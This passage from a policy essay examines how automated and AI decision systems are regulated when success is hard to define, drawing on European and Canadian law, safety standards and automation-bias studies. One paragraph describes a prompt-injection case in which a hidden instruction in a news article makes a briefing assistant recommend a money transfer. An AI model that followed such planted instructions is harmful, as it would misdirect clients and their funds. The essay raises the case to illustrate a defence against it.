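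Some systems of this broad kind have worked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The advice may have mattered more than the predictions, but the result makes it harder to presume that such programmes fail.

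A regulator could more easily check whether a system meets the definition of predictive optimisation than grade how hard its success is to specify, because the definition depends on what the software does and how people use its output. But the category is narrow. Of the four cases above, only the health programme clearly fits. Robodebt used no machine learning and predicted nothing, and a chatbot that flatters its users does not make decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan or a hospital place. The definition also leaves out essay-marking software that learns from human examiners, because such software imitates past judgements.

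Wang and colleagues also distinguish between cases within the category. They find a travel agency's predictions of who might want a holiday far less objectionable than predictions of child abuse, because a mistaken advertisement does little harm. They ask for stronger justification when the consequences are severe, people have little choice or the decision imposes a burden. Their proposal therefore combines a type of decision-making with the severity of its consequences, much like the versions of the specification criterion that keep existing tiers.

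### Human decisions as the alternative

People who make these decisions without software also use proxies, and may not know which ones. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that a manager accused of discrimination may lie or may sincerely misunderstand their own reasons. An investigator with access to an algorithm can find out which outcome it was trained to predict and which data it used, and can change one detail of an application to see whether the score changes.

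*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares two studies that Mullainathan co-wrote. For the first, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand spent months faxing invented résumés to employers and waiting for replies. Applicants with typically white names received 50% more calls for interview, but the result did not show which firms were at fault or how to change their managers' behaviour. In the second, the study of the health programme, the researchers could examine hundreds of thousands of scores and build a corrected version of the algorithm.

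Before they had algorithms, many agencies relied on rigid categories rather than the careful judgement of individual staff. Johnson and Zhang's *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) studies how US agencies allocate housing vouchers and school funds. Officials decide by hand which characteristics earn priority, such as an income below a threshold. Johnson and Zhang argue that researchers have neglected the drawbacks of this method and how predictive algorithms could narrow inequalities.

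The comparison should also include better alternatives. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that simple formulas a person can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. They also suggest lotteries among qualified applicants where nobody can reliably predict success. Either would be easier for an applicant to understand than a complex score.

A stated proxy helps only if someone can inspect it and has the power to act on what they find. Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits depend on rules requiring developers to store training data and other records and make them available. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan also calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors. Robodebt's proxy was simple enough for a tribunal to inspect in a single case, yet the government kept using it.

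### Separating the causes of harm

A vague objective was only one source of harm in these cases. One way to separate the sources is to ask which change would have prevented most of the harm.

Replacing cost with an equally measurable outcome removed most of the bias in the health programme. The broad goal of improving health was hard to define, but the developer did not need a full definition to find a better proxy. Cost was misleading because Black patients did not have equal access to doctors, and changing the proxy would not fix that.

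Incomplete data can cause harm even when the outcome being predicted is suitable. Wang and colleagues describe software that learned to predict that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. The records were correct, but those patients had done well because hospitals were already sending them to intensive care. Using the predictions to withdraw that care would have endangered them. A clearer statement of the goal would not have helped, because the records did not show what happens to such patients without intensive care.

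Robodebt's main fault was an unlawful policy. More exact software would have calculated the same false debts, and a clerk could have done so too, but more slowly. The remedy was to use fortnightly earnings, as the law required, and to stop when tribunals ruled against income averaging. Of the four cases, Robodebt had the objective that could be specified most precisely, and probably the best-documented severe harm.

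The feeds and the chatbot fit the specification account better, because user benefit is hard to define and approval is a tempting substitute. But commercial incentives also explain part of the harm. A company earns more when people return, whether or not they are better off, so it has a reason to keep a poor proxy even after finding a better one. A regulator who graded feeds as hard to specify would have had grounds to inspect Facebook's feed, but would have needed the company's internal test results to learn that it chose the weaker correction.

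## Other rules that tie control to how well success can be defined

Some older rules depend on something close to how hard it is to specify success. Several governments limit full automation to decisions that fixed rules can settle. Car makers follow a standard for hazards caused by incomplete specifications. Some regulators require a careful process where they cannot measure the result.

### A fixed rule and an open standard

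Suppose a country pays €150 a month for every child under 18 who lives there. This is a fixed rule, because the legislature decided in advance which facts matter. Software can calculate the payment from only a date of birth and an address, and anyone with the same two facts can check it.

Suppose the same law lets the benefits office pay more to a family "in particular hardship". This is an open standard, because the legislature named the aim and left an official to decide what meets it in each case. One family may have a sick parent and another a long commute to the only available job, and sensible officials could disagree about which needs the money more.

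The legislature could replace the standard with a rule that software could apply instantly, such as an extra €100 for every family with a monthly income below €1,500. But income would be a proxy for hardship, and a family with €1,600 and heavy medical bills would get nothing. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing for situations that come up often. Benefits offices handle many such situations, which makes automation attractive to them even where the rule fits some families badly.

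### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, on two conditions. According to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, another legal provision must permit the automation, and there must be "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of judgement). An authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. It has a margin of judgement when it decides whether a condition is met and the courts largely defer to its view, as they do with exam marks.

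Germany's household fee for public broadcasting fits these conditions well because nearly every home owes the same amount. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters automate fee notices, again only where there is no discretion or margin of judgement.

The exclusion resembles a test of specification difficulty but often gives a different answer. An official who may tow an illegally parked car has discretion, even when the violation is obvious. But the authorities must ban an "unreliable" trader from business. No programmer could fully define reliability, but German courts decide what it means, so the authority has no margin of judgement. The wording of section 35a would therefore not stop a legislature from automating the ban. German law mainly addresses who has the authority to choose, and only indirectly how likely software is to choose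 badly.

Separate German codes for taxes and social benefits have no such exclusion. They allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer can give such a reason by writing in the free-text field of a tax return. The benefits code also requires an authority to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. That duty would have been more useful against Robodebt than a ban on automating discretion, because averaging someone's income involves no discretion.

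### Bavaria removes the limit

German states have their own procedure laws, and some are moving away from the federal approach. Slides in *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), from the German e-government network NEGZ, describe a draft law in Hesse that would allow fully automated AI decisions except where the authority has discretion. Even there, the draft would allow them if officials already exercise that discretion in a settled way. This comes closer to a test of specification difficulty, because past decisions show what the authority would accept, though they may also contain its mistakes.

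Bavaria has gone further. A bill from its state government, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), permits fully automated decisions and the use of AI, subject to other law, and does not exclude discretionary decisions. The newspaper Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the state parliament passed the bill with the votes of the CSU and the Free Voters. Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge, said the most sensible first uses would be grants, public contracts, the licensing of markets and simple building permits.

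The Bavarian state government points out that state law still requires authorities to check automated systems regularly for suitability and objectivity, and to provide suitable controls and legal protection whenever they use AI. An authority may enforce a fully automated decision immediately only if a statute allows it. People can still challenge decisions in court.

The state's administrative judges doubt that courts could review such decisions properly. In *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen, 2026), their association questions whether an AI that works with probabilities can weigh an individual case and give the reasons the law requires. A German court normally examines the considerations behind an official's discretionary choice rather than replacing the choice with its own, and the judges ask what they should examine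 if nobody knows how the AI reached its result. This objection is stronger than the general claim that machines lack judgement, because it identifies a check that would stop working. Asking the AI for an explanation may not help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model's account of its reasoning need not reflect how it reached the answer.

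Herrmann replied to the bill's opponents that people also make decisions that fail in court, and that AI can draw on more information. Both may be true, but neither helps a judge decide what to review. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy into the courts. The number of successful appeals in the first few years should provide some evidence, though people tend to appeal only when they can see something is wrong.

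Austria is also loosening its limits on automated decisions. Existing procedure law requires a person to approve each decision, whether or not it involves discretion, according to the notes to the draft law published by Parlament Österreich. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house, voted for a legal basis for fully automated decisions, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The bill also covers benefits that an authority pays without an application, modelled partly on Austria's family allowance.

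### Finland and Canada

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. Under section 53e, an authority may automate a decision if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the matter requires "case-by-case consideration", or if an official has already assessed any points that require it. In the family benefits example, an official could decide whether a family is in particular hardship, and software could then check the children's ages, calculate the payment and issue the decision.

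This is more flexible than the German federal rule, because one open question does not rule out automating the decision. The risk is that an official who only ticks a box marked "hardship" may have little influence on the outcome. Finnish law requires people to write the processing rules in advance, which in practice excludes systems that learn their own criteria from past cases. Someone who is refused must generally be able to ask for a free review, which a person must decide.

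The Finnish authority judges for itself which matters need individual consideration, much as providers judge for themselves whether the AI Act's filter applies. It must record that judgement before it starts using the system, so an auditor can later compare it with the cases that went wrong.

Before a Canadian federal department automates a decision about a person or business, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four impact levels. The score rises if the system will make decisions or assessments that require judgement or discretion. But this is one question among dozens, so it can change the level only when the total is already near a boundary.

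The levels describe how severely a decision affects people's rights, health or economic interests. At level I the effects are typically brief and reversible, while at level IV they are irreversible and perpetual. A department may let software make the final decision at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV. Canada therefore treats discretion as a reason for somewhat more oversight, but a decision made by a fixed rule can still reach the top level if its consequences are grave.

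### Strict levels for precise targets

Engineers have long graded safety systems by the harm they prevent. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. Engineers can choose a level with a risk graph, one of the standard's methods, based on how bad the consequences would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, whether they could avoid it, and how likely the dangerous event is. Each level has a numerical target. A safety function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1 and fewer than one per 100 million hours at level 4.

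ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means drivers could hardly avoid the harm). If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives level D (the strictest), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The ratings below are illustrative.

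| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks at speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Both headlights fail at night | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Reversing light fails | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | None |

All three parts have a goal that anyone can state and a mechanic can test. Their levels differ only because the consequences of failure differ. The steering needs the most demanding checks even though its target is exact. Engineers can also set stricter numerical limits because the targets are measurable. For example, level D normally requires random hardware faults to cause fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

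A numerical target is less useful for mistakes in software or requirements, which do not occur at random the way worn parts fail. For these mistakes, the standards prescribe how people work, including how they review requirements and test code, and call for more rigorous methods at higher levels. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 accidents and near misses involving industrial control systems and attributed 44% mainly to inadequate specification, compared with 15% to design and implementation. The cases were selected, so the figures may not represent industry as a whole, but they suggest that poor specification can be a leading cause of failure even in systems with measurable targets.

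### When every part works as designed

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a car with a camera and learned software can be dangerous without any malfunction. For example, it might brake hard on a motorway because its software classifies a bridge's shadow as an obstacle, even though the camera, computer and brakes all work as designed.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, addresses such hazards. It covers functions that are insufficiently specified, sensors or software that perform too poorly in some conditions, and misuse a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They test known hazardous scenarios, such as the bridge shadow, and improve the function or restrict where it may operate. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation and long road trials, and keep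 watching for new ones after the car goes on sale.

Under the standard, engineers consider the severity of harm and whether people could avoid it when they decide how much risk to accept. An incomplete specification doesn't put a function in a higher safety level, but it changes the work engineers have to do, because they can't confirm that a car meets a requirement nobody has identified. This gives regulators a working example of the most cautious version of the proposal.

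One weakness of the method is that nobody knows how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. Engineers can test-drive a car until they rarely find new ones, but the next town may have unfamiliar road markings. The method would be even harder to use for the algebra tutor, because its failures are less noticeable than a car's sudden braking.

### Requiring a result or a process

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, explains how regulators might make a similar choice. A regulator can intervene when a firm plans its work, carries it out or produces results. A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, and leaves the method to the firm. A technology standard prescribes the equipment or method. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep records that an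 inspector can examine.

They argue that performance standards suit results the regulator can measure at reasonable cost. When the regulator cannot do this, the choice depends on how similar the firms are. If one method works for all of them, the regulator can prescribe it. If firms differ too much, requiring each to follow a management process may be the best option, because each firm knows its own operations better than the regulator does. Food safety is one of their main examples. An inspector cannot test every portion of chicken for bacteria, and a slaughterhouse and a cannery have different hazards, so each has to identify the points where contamination could occur and monitor them.

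AI systems often meet both conditions for management-based regulation, since they vary widely and many of their results are hard to measure. But the theory is about which type of regulation works, not how strict it should be. For example, a regulator can impose a lenient emissions limit or a very demanding food-safety process.

Either kind of rule can fail. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The limit was exact, but regulators enforced it through a laboratory test, and the company optimised for the test. Under management-based regulation, a firm may write an impressive plan and change little, particularly if the plan benefits the public but not the firm. There is some evidence that such rules can work. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear found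 that factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, though the effect faded after about six years.

Current AI rules partly fit this pattern. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators of self-driving cars and other autonomous physical systems tend to require testing and certification before use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for instance, in effect provides for a driving test. By contrast, the British rules they examine for online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU AI Act, rely mainly on governance, which means identifying risks, adding safeguards, monitoring for failures and correcting them.

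Reed and colleagues also identify a problem with management-based regulation, which assumes that a firm can foresee its risks and knows more about them than the regulator does. A bank that uses an AI agent built by one company and adapted by another may know little about how the agent fails, and the agent may reach its goal by steps nobody predicted. Requiring the bank to write a plan will not supply that knowledge, so the duty to plan may also have to extend to the companies that have it.

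### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a performance standard for AI. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions it applies to, ε. For an automatic braking system that recognises pedestrians, ε might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in an ageing sensor. A developer would then test the system on many altered images and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ.

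The proposal separates a political choice from a technical one. Engineers can estimate how often the system misses a pedestrian, but they cannot decide how many misses society should accept. The paper compares that decision to setting a safety integrity level under IEC 61508, which engineers must do before designing the system because the level determines what evidence they need.

Its example borrows a target from aviation of one failure per billion hours, which would be very hard to demonstrate. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that relates sample size to the margin of error. To estimate a failure rate to within one in a billion with 99% confidence, the formula requires:

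n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The underlying method, RoMA, needs fewer tests for each original image because it fits a normal distribution to the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer, then calculates how often that confidence would cross a threshold. The result depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work suggests that a wrong assumption does the most damage. In one check on a language model, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of slightly misspelled inputs would leave the answer unchanged, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is close, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

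With a looser margin of one in a thousand, the same formula requires about 2.3 million images, which a developer could test in an afternoon. That might be enough for a system whose mistakes do little harm, so the severity of a system's mistakes would determine how strict its certificate had to be.

Even successful certification would cover only the failures the authority had defined. The paper acknowledges that, with a badly chosen ε, the method could certify compliance with a flawed measure, and that it does not address fairness or conditions outside the tested range. The paper also reports that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, the aviation standard. The two 737 MAX crashes need not contradict this, because MCAS behaved as its requirements specified. Aviation's record is good evidence that strict certification can make software meet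 its requirements, but weak evidence that it can find wrong requirements.

### Reviewing what a fraud model is rewarded for

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue that when part of the result is hard to measure, a financial firm should review, approve and record changes to an AI system's reward function as it would changes to any other risk policy.

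Their example is software that approves or declines payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank an amount that soon appears in its accounts. Declining a genuine payment may embarrass a customer or drive them to another bank, but this harm is scattered and delayed, and often missing from the reward.

The effect on customers can be large. Suppose each fraud costs $200 and the bank counts a wrongly declined payment as a $5 loss. If *p* is the probability of fraud, approving a payment has an expected cost of 200*p* and declining it has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). The software minimizes expected cost by declining any payment with a fraud risk above 5 ÷ 205, or 2.4%. If a wrongly declined payment actually costs $50, the threshold should be 50 ÷ 250, or 20%. The software would decline a payment with a 10% risk under the first figure and approve it under the second, even though it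 would predict fraud equally well in both cases.

Aldridge and Krawciw would require the firm to write down both costs, or the ratio between them, before deployment and each time it retrains the model. Someone outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy would have to approve the figures. The firm would also check whether wrong refusals fall more heavily on groups that discrimination law protects. Software trained only to reduce fraud losses may learn to decline more payments from certain neighbourhoods, and overall accuracy figures might not show this.

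This resembles the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed, with an independent reviewer added. The reviewer cannot measure the full harm of a wrong refusal any better than the developer can, but can notice that the bank has valued it at $5 and ask why. Aldridge and Krawciw's method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour uses the same costs, so if the firm undervalues harm to customers, the method will also not be sensitive enough to that harm.

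The proposal is voluntary and its benefits are untested. US bank supervisors have expected independent validation of models since 2011, but Aldridge and Krawciw argue that such reviews assume a model stays the same between checks. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. Reviewing rewards would add a duty that most of these firms may not be ready to meet.

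### More oversight, different oversight or less automation

These precedents most strongly support using a different kind of oversight when success is hard to specify or test. Car makers search for unknown hazards when a specification may be incomplete, and food regulators inspect a firm's process when they cannot test every product. In both fields, potential harm still helps determine how strict the checks should be.

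Support for more oversight is weaker. Canada adds a few points for discretion, but a department cannot reach the top level on those points alone. The safety standards call for more rigorous work on requirements as the possible harm increases, regardless of how hard the requirements are to write.

A limit on automation has the clearest legal precedent, in Germany and Finland, but it applies to public authorities, whose decisions bind people and must withstand court review. It would not extend naturally to a tutoring app that a family buys. The German limit would apply to essay marking by a state exam board, because markers have a margin of judgement, but not to an algebra tutor that issues no official decisions.

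Bavaria's change shows that governments with similar legal traditions can disagree even about this limit. Critics of the change want people to make decisions that call for experience and tact, but this protects the public only if those people can recognise a bad decision and have time to correct it.

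## Does more human oversight help where success is hard to define?

A law that put AI systems in a stricter tier when success is hard to specify would probably require more human review of their output. This helps only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have mostly tested this on tasks with a known answer, especially reading medical scans.

### Knee scans and mammograms

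Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even against other evidence. In a 2023 experiment run from Peking University Third Hospital, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read the same 200 knee scans twice, looking for a torn ligament. They saw an AI system's diagnosis in only one of the two rounds, which were in random order and two weeks apart. For patients who had surgery, the diagnosis after the operation counted as the correct answer, and a panel of three specialists decided the other cases.

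With the AI's help, the clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician who had read the scan correctly without the AI followed it to a wrong diagnosis. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the 45.5% as an example of the AI Act's oversight duty failing. But that is a share of the 290 mistakes made with the AI, and the same clinicians made about 1,000 without it. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, which was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone, about 91%.

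Warnings did not prevent the bias. The researchers displayed the AI's confidence beside each diagnosis and told clinicians not to rely on it when confidence was low, but the AI misled them most in those cases. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them. Using a simulation based on the same data, the researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would have prevented 42% of the misleading cases and lost only 3% of the corrections. They did not test this on new readings.

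A study of mammograms had a much worse result. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that was wrong 30% of the time, so the study is better evidence of how far trust can mislead experts than of how often it does.

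Explaining the AI's reasoning may not help much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### When a second reviewer makes things worse

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

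e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. The table applies the formula to the knee study, treating the clinicians as reviewers of the AI, and to an invented hiring tool with the same error rate. The hiring tool's reviewers have no clear standard, so they correct fewer errors and overturn more good decisions.

| | Knee study | Invented hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
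| AI errors that a reviewer corrects (c) | 67% | 30% |
| Correct outputs that a reviewer overturns (f) | 0.7% | 5% |
| Error rate without review | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Error rate with one reviewer | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| Error rate with two reviewers | 2.2% | 13.3% |

The last row assumes that either reviewer can overturn the AI and that the two make mistakes independently. People who trust the same software probably make some of the same mistakes, so a second reader of knee scans would help less than the table suggests.

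More accurate AI also leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct. If the knee software had been wrong only 1% of the time, clinicians with the same values of *c* and *f* would have introduced almost as many errors as they removed.

An employer could not fill in the right-hand column with real figures, because it would first have to define a correct shortlist. Without that definition, it could add reviewers for years and not learn whether they were helping.

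### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested human review with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

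Some professionals chose alone, while others had advice from either a "generic" AI or a "fair" AI. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality. The generic AI used them, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those who had advice which AI it came from, and warned that the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their review did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before the choices began, Germans and Italians had both tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers sometimes overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate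 it.

Inattention may be only part of the explanation. In the researchers' checks, the generic models predicted performance with about 91% to 92% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones. Professionals whose pay depended on their applicants' performance therefore had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They had been instructed to "review" the recommendations but not told which aim should take priority, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

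Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scores shortlists on gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. The fairest lists came from recruiters who reviewed the recommendations, then searched for more candidates themselves. NERDS, the research group behind the study, adds that more deliberation by recruiters led to fairer results.

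This is the best evidence here that more human effort can help in a field with a vague objective. But the researchers scored gender fairness, which they could calculate, and a list that is fairer by that measure may not contain better candidates. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations may also have differed in other ways from those who used them.

Reviewers can also catch errors when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff saw some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. HIIG, a German research institute, argues in a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. A loan officer may know why an applicant's income fell, but two officers who know this might still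 make different decisions.

### What reviewers judge against

When two clinicians disagree about a ligament, a surgeon can often find out who was right, but two recruiters who disagree about an applicant may each be right about something the employer wants.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) shows how even a numerical standard can leave success hard to define. Suppose a provider of hiring software treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The selection rate is 30% for women and 40% for men, a ratio of 75%, so the shortlist fails. Selecting one more woman or one fewer man would make the rates equal.

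The employer's reviewer may still think the shortlist is fair, since a single applicant accounts for the whole difference. A court might disagree with both the provider and the reviewer, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistics. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the outcome of a legal proceeding can only be assessed through another legal procedure.

Without an agreed answer, automation bias is also hard to prove. A reviewer who accepts the shortlist may have stopped paying attention or may agree with it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of haste. They also note that the AI Act requires providers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but its test for high-risk systems does not consider how strongly a system encourages that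 bias. A provider worried about liability might push reviewers to be so skeptical that they reject good recommendations.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. Under its framework, reviewers need access to the right information, and they must be able to notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. They also need the skill and authority to act, and a remedy that works in the situation. Gaube and colleagues say clear standards for what counts as problematic behaviour help with interpretation.

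A technician in the server hall can meet all these conditions with a thermometer and an off switch. A teacher overseeing the algebra tutor may have a complete record of every exercise and full authority to stop the program, but cannot tell from the record whether a pupil understands the algebra. Giving the pupil a ten-minute test without the tutor would help much more than spending longer on the record.

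The framework also separates reviewing individual outputs from looking for patterns across many cases. Some faults show up only in the patterns. In the American health programme, doctors reviewing individual patients corrected little of the racial bias that researchers found in thousands of records. Giving one analyst the data would probably have helped more than hiring more doctors to review referrals.

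People can also write narrow, checkable rules for a vague task. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) imagine an AI assistant that drafts client briefings at a financial firm. An attacker hides an instruction in a news article, and the assistant adds advice to wire money to a particular account. A busy manager, who has trusted the assistant for four months, sends the draft. Nobody can fully define a good briefing, but the firm could have written a rule that news articles may inform a summary but not produce recommendations to act. Software could then have blocked the draft before the manager saw it. However, such a rule catches only the dangers someone has thought of.

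### The missing direct comparison

No one appears to have tested directly whether human review works less well when success is harder to define. The medical and hiring experiments differ in their reviewers, software and incentives, so comparing their results cannot answer the question. Automation bias also appeared, sometimes severely, in tasks with a known answer, but in those tasks someone else can measure the errors caused by bad advice and correct them.

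The closest broad comparison, a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. These pairs did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions. The analysis didn't sort tasks by how precisely success could be defined, but creative work often has a vaguer objective, so the result counts somewhat against the idea that vagueness makes people less useful. However, few of the experiments involved creative tasks, and writing with an AI differs from checking its work.

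A direct test could use essay marking. Researchers would collect essays on which experienced examiners agree and essays on which they disagree, then give new examiners AI marks inflated by the same amount for both groups. If the AI marks shifted the new examiners' marks more on the disputed essays, vagueness would have made the examiners easier to mislead. Researchers could measure that shift without knowing the correct mark for a disputed essay, but they could not tell whether the final mark was right.

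### Reassurance without protection

Requiring human review can do harm even when reviewers introduce no errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that people cannot reliably perform the required oversight. An agency can still justify adopting a flawed or controversial algorithm by saying that a person will check it. The requirement makes the algorithm look legitimate without fixing it, and lets the agency and the software company blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

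Green's argument is especially strong when objectives are vague. An agency may add a human reviewer hoping to get both the consistency of a fixed rule and the flexibility of human discretion. It may get neither if nobody has decided when the reviewer should depart from the software's recommendation.

Others share part of this concern. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions overly optimistic. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says a regulator can see whether a company has appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether that reviewer could catch an error. A stricter tier could therefore create its own specification gap, because companies could employ more reviewers without anyone knowing whether they prevent harm.

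A regulator could narrow that gap by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would work well for knee scans. In hiring, it would work for clear violations, such as rejecting an applicant for lacking a qualification the job does not require, but not for doubtful judgements about who would fit the job best.

Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, since the clinicians in the knee study corrected about two-thirds of the AI's errors. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because no one can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected without a promise of human review. Green's remedy does not depend on settling either point. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to write a justification for using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public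 review. Without that evidence, the agency would have to find another safeguard or drop the algorithm.

### Alternatives to reviewing each case

The simplest alternative is to ban software from some decisions altogether. German federal law does not go this far. It rules out full automation where an authority has discretion, but does not stop software from advising the official. A complete ban would prevent officials from following wrong recommendations from software, but it would also give up any benefit the software offers, and officials may be biased or inconsistent. In the knee study, a ban would have led to about 700 more mistakes.

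A right to contest decisions uses what the affected person knows, so it suits cases like Robodebt, where a payslip could often disprove the debt. But the scheme outlasted many successful appeals, so a regulator would also need the power to suspend a system after repeated successful challenges. The right does little for people who do not know anything has gone wrong, such as the Turkish pupils whose exam scores fell after using a chatbot but who did not think they had learned less.

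Audits of outcomes can find such hidden failures, but only after a delay. In the earlier example, the algebra tutor lost about 745 units of value over a school year. Testing students every 45 days without the tutor's help would limit the loss to about 186 units, provided the school acted on the results at once.

Audits are harder when a decision prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of them, but if 80% of 50 such borrowers repaid, the estimated repayment rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 400 borrowers, the margin would fall to about 4 points. A bank can absorb some bad loans to get better information, but a hospital could not withhold urgent treatment at random to check its software, so the severity of a mistake limits where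 this method can be used.

When people disagree about the goal, they cannot use an audit to decide which outcome to measure. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that societies have long dealt with this problem in criminal sentencing. Nobody has managed to specify the correct punishment for every convicted person. Democracies instead specify how people make the decision and how they may change the law behind it, rather than handing the choice to an all-powerful judge. A court can follow such rules, and an appeal court can check that it did, even when reasonable people disagree about the sentence.

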